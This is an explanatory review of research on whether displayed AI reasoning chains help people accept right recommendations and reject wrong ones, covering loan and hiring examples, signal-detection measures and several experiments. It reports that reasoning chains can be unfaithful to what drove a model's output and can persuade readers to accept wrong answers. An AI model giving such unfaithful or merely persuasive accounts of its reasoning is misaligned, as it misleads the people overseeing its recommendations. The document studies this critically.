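# Do Displayed Reasoning Chains Help People Interpret AI Recommendations Correctly?

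## What would it mean for a reasoning chain to make interpretation more accurate?

Many AI systems give advice that a person then accepts or rejects. For example, a credit model might recommend declining a loan application, a screening tool might rank job candidates, or a chatbot might answer a question about a contract. Some of these systems run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to generate new text and can produce reasons as easily as answers. A *reasoning chain* is any step-by-step justification in words that appears with an AI answer. Companies display reasoning chains because they assume that people judge a recommendation better when they can read the reasons for it.

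*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that research on explainable AI began with narrow systems that were expert in one domain but opaque to their users. Designers wanted to know how to get people to trust reliable systems whose reasoning they could not follow. Language models, by contrast, produce fluent, plausible explanations for their answers, whether right or wrong. This makes it easy to raise trust, but hard to get people to trust the right answers and distrust the wrong ones.

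### The claim at its strongest

The claim under test is that people who see the reasons for a recommendation can check them, and so accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones more often than people who see only the recommendation.

Suppose a loan officer's software recommends declining an applicant because repayments would take 52% of the household's monthly income. The officer sees in the file that the income figure leaves out a second salary, recalculates the percentage and overrules the recommendation. Without the reasons, the officer would have had to repeat the whole assessment to find the mistake. The claim that displayed reasoning improves interpretation is attractive because checking one step usually takes less work than solving the problem from the start.

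The argument that a reasoning chain makes interpretation more accurate depends on four conditions. The chain must show premises and inferences that the answer alone leaves out. The reader must have something to check them against, such as a case file, a calculator or professional knowledge. Flaws must be more common in the chains behind wrong recommendations than in those behind right ones, because otherwise finding a flaw, or finding none, wouldn't help the reader judge the recommendation. And the reader must do the checking and act on the result. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, take two of these conditions from earlier research, namely that explanations help only people who can verify the answer, and that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

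These conditions narrow the group of readers whom reasons could help. People who can already solve the problem do not need them, and people with no background in the subject cannot evaluate them because, according to Palod and colleagues, every explanation is equally opaque to them. The claim is most likely to hold for people in between, who can follow an argument they could not have produced. Palod and colleagues targeted this group by asking high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance examination.

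A reasoning chain can help people check a recommendation even if the chain is not a true record of how the model reached its answer. A valid proof establishes a theorem however the mathematician found it. In the same way, a loan officer can use a sound calculation to confirm a recommendation even if the software reached it differently.

The main alternative to the claim is that reasoning chains persuade people whether or not the recommendation is right. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research in which fluent explanations made people feel they understood more when their comprehension had not improved. It also cites work on "placebic" explanations, which have no content but still influenced people's trust in a system. If reasoning chains work like that, readers will accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. Both accounts predict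 that people will agree with the AI more often when it is right, but only the persuasion account predicts that they will also agree more often when it is wrong. A test of the claim therefore has to include wrong recommendations.

Article 14(4)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, be enabled "to correctly interpret" its output. Whether a displayed reasoning chain helps meet this requirement depends on what interpretation means and whether the chain improves it.

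### The forms a reasoning chain takes

The term "reasoning chain" covers texts with quite different origins. A *reasoning trace*, also known as a chain of thought, is the raw intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. Developers train some models, often called reasoning models, to generate long traces because these improve the answers. Any readability for outsiders is incidental. A trace can run to many pages and include false starts.

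A *reasoning summary* is a shortened rewrite of the trace for the user. A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification that a model writes for an existing answer. A *two-sided explanation* is also written after the answer, but gives arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided form to asking a conference paper's reviewers for arguments for both acceptance and rejection, so that the decision-maker can judge how far to trust the rating.

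The model that explains an answer may not be the one that gave it. In the materials that Palod and colleagues prepared, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose traces are open to inspection, produced the answers and traces, GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations. A reader of a post-hoc explanation was therefore reading one model's argument for another model's answer. Commercial products divide the work in a similar way, as the next section shows for summaries.

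Layout can also affect interpretation. Lim and colleagues distinguish the trace from its "reasoning representation", the form in which users see it. They had GPT-5 answer the same problems in six formats, including a bare answer, a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller subproblems, and a general template applied to the case at hand. Two displays can therefore present the same answer and much the same reasoning but differ in how easily a reader finds the step that matters.

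The timing of the reasoning can also differ. Fernandes and colleagues showed one group the full trace first and kept the answer behind a button, so that participants could form their own view before seeing it. Another group got a summary and the answer together. People who read the reasons before the answer are working on the problem rather than reviewing a conclusion, so the same text may have a different effect than it would afterwards.

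### What the main assistants display in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw reasoning trace from customers of their programming interfaces (APIs), which other companies use to build a model into their own software. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to its Claude models, the displayed text is "never the raw chain of thought". It is a summary written by a different model from the one answering the request. On the current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the API returns an empty field unless the developer requests the summary. On several of these models, a request that tries to elicit the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused.

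OpenAI has nearly the same policy, according to its guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not expose the raw reasoning, and developers receive a summary only if they opt in. Google's interface returns only the final output by default, according to *Gemini thinking*, a guide to models up to Gemini 3.8. Developers can turn on "thought summaries", which Google defines as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts.

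People who use a chat app directly tend to see more than these defaults suggest. In the Claude app, an expandable "Thinking" section above the answer contains a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* recommends reviewing it for "verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". The section occasionally breaks off when the company's safety systems flag part of the reasoning as potentially harmful. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) describes a summarised chain in ChatGPT that a summariser model reviews for harmful content before the user sees it. Fernandes and colleagues add that ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down. Users of either app can therefore accept an answer without opening the reasoning.

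DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does the opposite. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, thinking is on by default and the interface returns the chain of thought in a separate field alongside the answer. Developers can then show their users the whole trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, also give developers the raw trace, but OpenAI advises developers not to show it to end users.

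When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it made the model's raw thought process visible, partly because watching it made answers easier to "understand and check" (*Claude's extended thinking*, 2025). Anthropic also warned that malicious users might study the trace to get round the model's safeguards, and said it could not be certain that the trace represented what was going on inside the model. It now summarises traces, and gives the prevention of misuse as its reason. OpenAI's reasons for its advice on gpt-oss are that a raw trace may contain harmful content and may reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private. These are reasonable grounds for withholding a trace, but they have no bearing on whether a summary leaves the reader better or worse at judging the answer.

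Default display settings matter when applying the research to real oversight. If a firm builds a candidate-screening tool on one of the three American interfaces and keeps the defaults, its recruiters will see no reasoning text from the model's own trace. If they do see reasons, someone has either switched on the summary or had a model write a justification as part of the answer. Evidence about raw traces comes from models that expose them. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-5 for the groups that saw an answer alone or a summary, but had to use the open gpt-oss-20b for the group that saw a full trace, because GPT-5 provides only summaries. They kept only test questions on which the two models performed equally well, which removes much of the difference in answer quality. The models' writing styles may still differ in ways unrelated to length.

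### Three things "interpret correctly" can mean

Suppose the loan officer's screen shows "Decline. Estimated probability of default: 18%." The officer might interpret this output correctly or incorrectly in three separate respects.

One is *understanding the output*. A loan officer needs to know whether the 18% is the probability of default within a year, the probability over the whole life of the loan, or a position in a ranking of applicants. An officer who mistakes a probability for a ranking has misread the output, whether or not the recommendation is sound. A definition on the screen or an hour of training would probably help more here than a chain of reasons. Readers also have to understand the chain itself. Lim and colleagues test for what they call structural understanding: whether a reader can pick out the step that carries a key inference, notice where the approach changes, and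 trace which steps depend on which.

Another is *judging the output*, or deciding whether the recommendation is right. The strongest form of the claim is that reasoning chains help people do this. Experimenters can test it directly when they know the correct answer, as with exam questions, by asking participants to accept or reject the recommendation. A finer version of the test, which Lim and colleagues call error detection and localization, measures whether readers can tell that a chain contains a mistake and identify the step where it occurs. Recommendations about loans and job candidates are harder to score. When a bank turns down an applicant, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid the loan.

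The last is *knowing how the output came about*. Perhaps the model relied on income, as stated in the chain, or perhaps the applicant's postcode determined the output and income was added afterwards as a more acceptable reason. Palod and colleagues use the term "provenance explanation" for a text that readers take to describe where the answer came from. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a reasoning chain reports what determined the model's output. In the 2025 announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that its models very often base decisions on factors not discussed in their thinking.

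A reasoning chain can succeed in one of these respects and fail in the others. The officer may know exactly what the 18% refers to without knowing whether declining is right. A chain with a correct calculation may lead the officer to the right decision but give a false picture of what drove the model. If the postcode determined the recommendation, a perfectly faithful chain would reveal possible discrimination, but it would not by itself establish whether this applicant will default.

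Researchers and companies that recommend showing reasons do not always have the same kind of accuracy in mind. Lim and colleagues set faithfulness aside and ask whether a display helps people inspect and verify an answer. Fernandes and colleagues similarly treat traces as something users respond to, whether or not the traces are internally valid. The advice on Anthropic's help page, by contrast, concerns how Claude reached its conclusion. Google likewise suggests that developers who get a disappointing response study the thought summary to see how the model arrived at it. Helpfulness and faithfulness need separate evidence, because a summary could help people spot wrong answers even if it misrepresents how the model reached them.

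### How to measure better judgement

The main measures of accurate interpretation are the share of right recommendations that people accept and the share of wrong recommendations that they accept. Rejecting a right recommendation is *underreliance*, and accepting a wrong one is *overreliance*. If reasoning chains make interpretation more accurate, people who see them should accept more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones than people who see the same recommendations without them.

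*Accuracy* combines the two into the share of all judgements that are correct. If *p* is the proportion of recommendations that are right, then

accuracy = *p* × (acceptance of right) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − acceptance of wrong).

Because *p* appears in the formula, accuracy depends on the system as well as the person. If the system is nearly always right, someone who accepts every answer without reading anything scores nearly 100%. Palod and colleagues guarded against this by giving each participant four right and four wrong answers. This makes overreliance easy to see, but it also makes the system much less reliable than one most organisations would knowingly deploy.

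Palod and colleagues also report *false trust*, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. This corresponds to the error rate an organisation experiences, since it acts on the recommendations that people accept. But it too varies with the reliability of the AI, and a person can keep it low by accepting very few answers. They acknowledge this weakness and also report how often people accepted correct answers.

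*Discrimination* is how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones, apart from any general readiness to accept. The usual measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise:

d′ = z(acceptance of right) − z(acceptance of wrong).

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(25%) is about −0.67. The measure d′ is based on a model in which each recommendation gives the reader some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right recommendations give stronger impressions on average than wrong ones, with equal scatter around both averages, and the reader accepts a recommendation when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. The distance between the two averages is d′. A reader who accepts right and wrong recommendations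 equally often has a d′ of 0. A reader who accepts 69% of right recommendations and 31% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1, and rates of 84% and 16% give a d′ of about 2. Lowering the threshold raises both acceptance rates but doesn't change d′.

The measure is based on two bell curves of equal width, which real impressions may not follow. The formula also fails when an acceptance rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite at those values. People reach them easily in short experiments. With four right answers per participant, only five acceptance rates are possible, and two of them are 0% and 100%. Researchers handle this by pooling participants or adjusting the extreme values.

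*Calibration of confidence* concerns how people assess their own judgements. Somebody who reports 80% confidence on each of fifty judgements is well calibrated at that level if forty are right, and overconfident if only thirty are. Fernandes and colleagues distinguish how closely people's overall self-assessment matches their performance from how well their confidence separates their correct judgements from their mistakes. A person who is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every item has a perfectly accurate overall self-assessment, but their confidence doesn't separate correct judgements from mistakes at all. That separation is useful to an overseer because doubt about a mistaken judgement prompts a second look at it.

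The most demanding standard, often called *complementarity*, is that a person and an AI together perform better than either does alone. If a person working unaided is right 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and the two together 76%, the AI has improved the person's accuracy, but the pair falls short of the standard because the AI alone is more accurate. To test this standard, a study needs a group that works without any AI. All three groups in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment received the model's answers, so the experiment can show whether reasons add anything to an answer, but not whether people would have done better or worse on their own.

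### Why trust and satisfaction ratings are no substitute

Researchers and companies often ask users how far they trust a system, how helpful they found an explanation, or which format they prefer. These questions are easy to ask and the answers are commercially useful, but they don't show whether users' judgement has improved, because a rating doesn't record whether the recommendation was right. Reported trust may rise just as much when reasons lead people to accept more wrong answers as when they lead people to accept more right ones.

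Ratings can also change when judgement does not. Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries raised trust without raising performance, and Lim and colleagues found that the formats people preferred were not the ones that best helped them find errors. Successfully checking a wrong answer should lower a reader's trust in it, although Anthropic's 2025 announcement put the checking of answers under the heading "Trust", as though the two went together. Overseers need to trust recommendations more when they are correct and less when they are wrong, and researchers can tell whether they do only by comparing the recommendations with the correct answers.

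### An invented example

These made-up numbers show how the measures can give conflicting results. One group judges recommendations without reasons and accepts 75% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. A similar group sees the same recommendations with reasons and accepts 88% of the right ones and 69% of the wrong ones.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 75% | 88% |
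| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50% | 69% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 70% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Share of accepted recommendations that are wrong, AI right 80% of the time | 14.3% | 16.4% |
| Share of accepted recommendations that are wrong, AI right 50% of the time | 40% | 43.9% |

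Discrimination barely changes, with d′ at 0.67 (0.67 − 0) without reasons and about 0.67 (1.17 − 0.50) with them. The reasons have made people more willing to accept recommendations but no better at telling good ones from bad. In the bell-curve model, a lower threshold shrinks the gap between the two acceptance rates as acceptance of right recommendations nears its ceiling. d′ corrects for this, but simple subtraction does not, so the drop in the gap from 25 percentage points to 19 makes readers seem to have got worse.

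Showing reasons can make people's judgements more or less accurate overall, depending on how often the system is right. Out of 1,000 recommendations from the system that is right 80% of the time, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Without reasons, people accept 600 of the right ones and reject 100 of the wrong ones, for 700 correct judgements. With reasons, they accept 704 and reject 62, for 766. An experimenter who tested only this system would report that reasons improve judgement by 6.6 percentage points. If the system is right half the time and people accept right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, reasons reduce the number of correct judgements from 625 to 595, and an experimenter who tested only that system would report that reasons do harm.

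Reasons raise acceptance of right recommendations by 13 percentage points and of wrong ones by 19. If *p* is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, reasons leave people's overall accuracy unchanged when 13*p* = 19(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 19/32, or about 59%. Reasons improve people's accuracy when the AI is right more often than that, and reduce it when the AI is right less often.

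These calculations treat the two kinds of error as equally bad, which they often are not. If acting on a wrong recommendation does three times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the break-even point rises to about 81%. Reasons that appeared to help with the 80% system then do slight harm, even though people behave exactly as before.

Someone who accepted every recommendation from the 80% system without reading anything would score 80%, better than either group. With reasons, people still reject 96 right recommendations in order to catch 62 wrong ones. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a reader with a d′ of 0.67 who chose the best possible threshold for this system would reach only about 80.2%, by accepting nearly every recommendation. The organisation could have achieved a larger gain than the rise from 70% to 76.6% by telling people how often the system is right and leaving out the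 reasons.

If the reasons had worked as the claim predicts, people would have accepted fewer wrong recommendations (the second row of the table). Suppose people with reasons accepted the same 88% of right recommendations but only 31% of wrong ones. Then d′ would be about 1.67, and accuracy would be 84.2% with the stronger system and 78.5% with the weaker one. In both cases people would be more accurate than if they accepted everything, because they could tell which recommendations to refuse.

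## What did experiments on AI explanations find before reasoning models?

Researchers were testing AI explanations well before language models wrote long reasoning traces. The AI was usually a narrow classifier or a statistical formula. The explanation was typically a list of the most important inputs, highlights on the words that had influenced a text classifier, or a sentence or two of argument. Many early results looked good because people who received recommendations with explanations were more accurate than people working alone.

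Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight tasks from earlier experiments, and the person and the AI together did not beat the AI working alone on any of them. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone scored 51.1%, people with the AI scored 74.6%, and the AI alone scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much better, people can raise their score just by agreeing with it more often.

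### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing test items on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Some participants judged 50 reviews, either of beers or of books, as positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of these. Others answered 20 practice questions for the American law school admission test (LSAT), and the AI was right on 65% of those. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each group. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation.

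For the reviews, the explanation was highlighting on influential words. For the LSAT, it was an argument of at most two sentences for the recommended option. One of the researchers wrote these arguments by condensing the practice book's explanation when the option was right and inventing a similar-sounding one when it was wrong.

In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights.

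The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly persuade people to agree. But on the book reviews, highlights improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes may have been easy to see. They also tried highlighting the evidence for both verdicts, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

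The AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions, so the breakdown by right and wrong answers depends on few items. The comparison group also saw a confidence score, so the experiment measures the effect of adding an explanation to that score, not to an answer alone. Still, the LSAT arguments closely resemble the post-hoc explanations that language models now write. Fernandes and colleagues' 2026 finding that reasoning summaries raised trust but not performance is consistent with the experiment's results.

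### Seeing how a model works

Highlights and made-up arguments may reveal little about the model, and people might catch more errors if they could see how it really worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two features or eight. With one exception, everybody saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the display differed.

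People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have been more accurate if they had. The researchers also included an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula overpriced. People who could see the weights corrected its price less than people who could not, even though the weights showed that the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000.

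The effect appeared again when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels. It did not appear in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself. The finding on errors comes from lay participants and only two artificial apartments, so it may not apply to experts or to other kinds of mistake.

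"Interpret correctly" can mean understanding how a model produced its output or judging whether that output is right. The weights were a perfectly faithful explanation because they were the model itself. Seeing them helped people better understand how the model produced its output, but did not help them judge whether it was right.

### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. The table splits these averages by whether the AI gave an explanation, with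 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| People with AI, compared with | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |

Neither difference is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might work less on explanations and more on questions such as how to divide a task between people and AI.

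This supports Bansal and colleagues' main result, but it is not independent evidence because the pool includes their experiments. The average combines highlights, weights and written arguments. It also measures overall performance, so it would not reveal whether explanations help people when the AI is right and hurt them when it is wrong. Results varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

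Newer data make the answer less certain. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The gain was also larger where the AI was stronger than the person. Explanations could therefore have increased the gain simply by making people defer to a stronger AI, so the finding does not show that people became better at spotting wrong answers.

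### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations so often fail because they improve a decision only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer.

Suppose an AI marks a route out of a maze. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow the marked line and see whether it crosses a wall. Now suppose an AI prices an apartment and lists its weights, with each bathroom adding $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. A reader knows how the AI arrived at the price but still doesn't know whether the apartment would sell for that much.

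To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so without the explanations. Seven of the 29 results concern explanations in words, some of which allowed verification and some of which did not. For example, a passage from a trusted source can confirm where Einstein was born, but Fok and Weld class the LSAT arguments as impossible to verify.

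The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. Vaccaro and colleagues' two analyses don't test the theory, because they compare experiments with and without explanations but don't distinguish between kinds of explanation.

A valid route through a maze proves that there is a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, an AI can give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who correctly spots the flaw may then reject the answer, which is underreliance.

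Many real decisions cannot be verified when people make them. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications with the same AI recommendation, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual measure, accepting the recommendation counts as correct in one case and as overreliance in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. They would rather ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. This is a fair objection to scoring loan decisions by their outcomes, but it is weaker for experiments with exam questions, where a careful reader could in principle have found the mistake.

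Verification also depends on what the reader already knows. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (effect size 0.54). In experiments they cite by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People who classified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People who looked for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

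### Whether people bother to check

People benefit from a checkable explanation only if they check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept the AI's answer when checking does not seem worth it. On this view, overreliance is a choice that designers can influence by changing how much effort checking takes or how much people gain from it.

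They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who decided which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Seeing the route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. It also made no difference in mazes of 25 by 25, although the researchers had expected it to. In the largest mazes, of 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits, and in an additional analysis they were also more accurate overall.

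The other experiments changed the costs and benefits in different ways:

- **Written directions.** When the researchers replaced the drawn route with a list such as "left, left, up, right", people accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation, at every maze size.
- **Obvious errors.** When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, however.
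- **Pay.** People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
- **Value to the user.** People would give up more pay for a drawn route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and more for a drawn route than for written directions.

Explanations therefore reduced overreliance when both the task was hard to do alone and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than doing the task. The written directions are the most relevant case for understanding reasoning chains. They contained the same information as the drawn route, so a patient reader could have used them to verify the answer, but people did not. An explanation does not necessarily reduce overreliance just because readers could use it to check the answer.

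Vasconcelos and colleagues use the theory to reinterpret earlier failures. They suggest that judging the tone of a review is so easy that an explanation saves no work, while the LSAT arguments were too complicated to be much help. This fits Bansal and colleagues' results, but they proposed it after the fact. They also suggest that making people think first reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment because blind acceptance then took more effort. The blue line resembles Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' warning about odd apartments, since people in both experiments caught more errors once the display pointed to the problem.

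The mazes were an unusually favourable test of explanations. The route shown crossed a wall whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who checked the route carefully could tell whether to accept the suggestion. But an AI that explains itself in words can reach a wrong answer through steps that all look reasonable. The participants also had little at stake, so clinical trials are a better guide to how professionals behave when an error could hurt someone.

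### How explanations might mislead

Both theories treat an explanation as a tool that people may or may not use. The alternative is that explanations mainly persuade.

One reason may be that people can mistake fluency for understanding. A related effect is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in far more detail than they do. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. A displayed argument could strengthen the illusion, because readers can agree with each sentence without reconstructing the argument, and so never discover the gaps in their understanding.

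Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for a similar effect with explanations that had no content in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They took the idea from Langer and colleagues' experiment with 120 people at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. With a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), 94% agreed, and with an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), 93% did.

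Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to use a prototype app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On a five-point scale, participants' median rating of their own understanding of how the algorithm worked was 3 without explanations and 4 with either kind. The median ratings for trust in the algorithm and its recommendations were 3 with no explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones.

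The explanations may have affected decisions too. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. None of the ten people in the group without explanations chose it, but four out of ten did in each of the other groups. Groups this small provide only weak evidence. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meals would give the best result. The people who chose the salad after reading the empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

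Other results on this point conflict. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate they had seen it be. This suggests that people judge a system's quality by the quality of its explanations. But *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) tested "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI works, by asking people to guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave these explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

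In the maze experiments, written directions did not make people accept more wrong exits, which is also evidence that not every explanation raises acceptance. The LSAT arguments, however, did lower accuracy when the AI was wrong. The results probably differ because an argument makes a case for an answer, while a list of turns does not. If so, reasoning chains are more like the LSAT arguments than the maze directions.

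### What the theories predict for a long reasoning chain

Some steps in a reasoning chain are as easy to check as a marked route, such as the repayment figure that the loan officer compared with the file. Other steps are more like feature weights. "The applicant's work history suggests instability" shows the officer what counted against the applicant, but the officer can't verify the inference from any document. If Fok and Weld are correct, chains should help most when the answer depends on steps that are easy to check, as with arithmetic or the wording of a contract, and should help little with forecasts of who will repay a loan or do well in a job.

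People may also be unable to check a ranking when only the top option is explained. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing people a route to one exit would not help them decide which of three exits is nearest, but that showing routes to all three would. By the same logic, a recruiter who reads a long case for the top candidate still cannot tell whether the second candidate is better.

According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory, the length of a reasoning chain is the main obstacle to checking it. People will probably skim or skip several pages of reasoning, which are more like the written directions than the drawn route. If one of twenty steps is wrong, a reader who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. A summary takes less effort to read but may leave out the wrong step. The theory also predicts that people will check more when the stakes are higher or when the display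 marks the steps most likely to be wrong.

The theories disagree most about hard problems. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped only with the hardest mazes, where a drawn route was still easy to follow. The steps in solving a difficult physics problem are usually difficult too, so an explanation may save readers little or no effort. If fluency persuades people, a reasoning chain should do the most harm on hard problems, because readers who cannot assess the steps can judge only the quality of the writing. They would then accept more wrong answers with the chain than without it.

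## Do people judge AI answers better when they see the model's reasoning?

If fluent writing persuades people, a reasoning chain should do the most harm on problems that readers can't solve themselves. Few experiments with language models have compared how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without reasons, and the researchers' conclusions are sometimes more pessimistic than their data justify.

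### Hard science problems

Palod and colleagues ran the test that best fits the question. They randomly assigned high-school graduates to five groups of about 25. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of reasoning chain. The d′ values in the table were calculated by applying the formula to the published acceptance rates.

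| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The trace and two-sided explanation groups both got about 60% of their judgements right, compared with about 53% in the answer-only group. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this for traces,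 because a trace that merely persuaded people would have led them to accept more of the wrong answers too.

The conclusion fits the post-hoc explanations a little better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no reasons, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with traces and 43.9% with post-hoc explanations, although Palod and colleagues write that both increased it. The summary also beat the bare answer on both acceptance rates, so the two-sided explanation was not the only display to do so.

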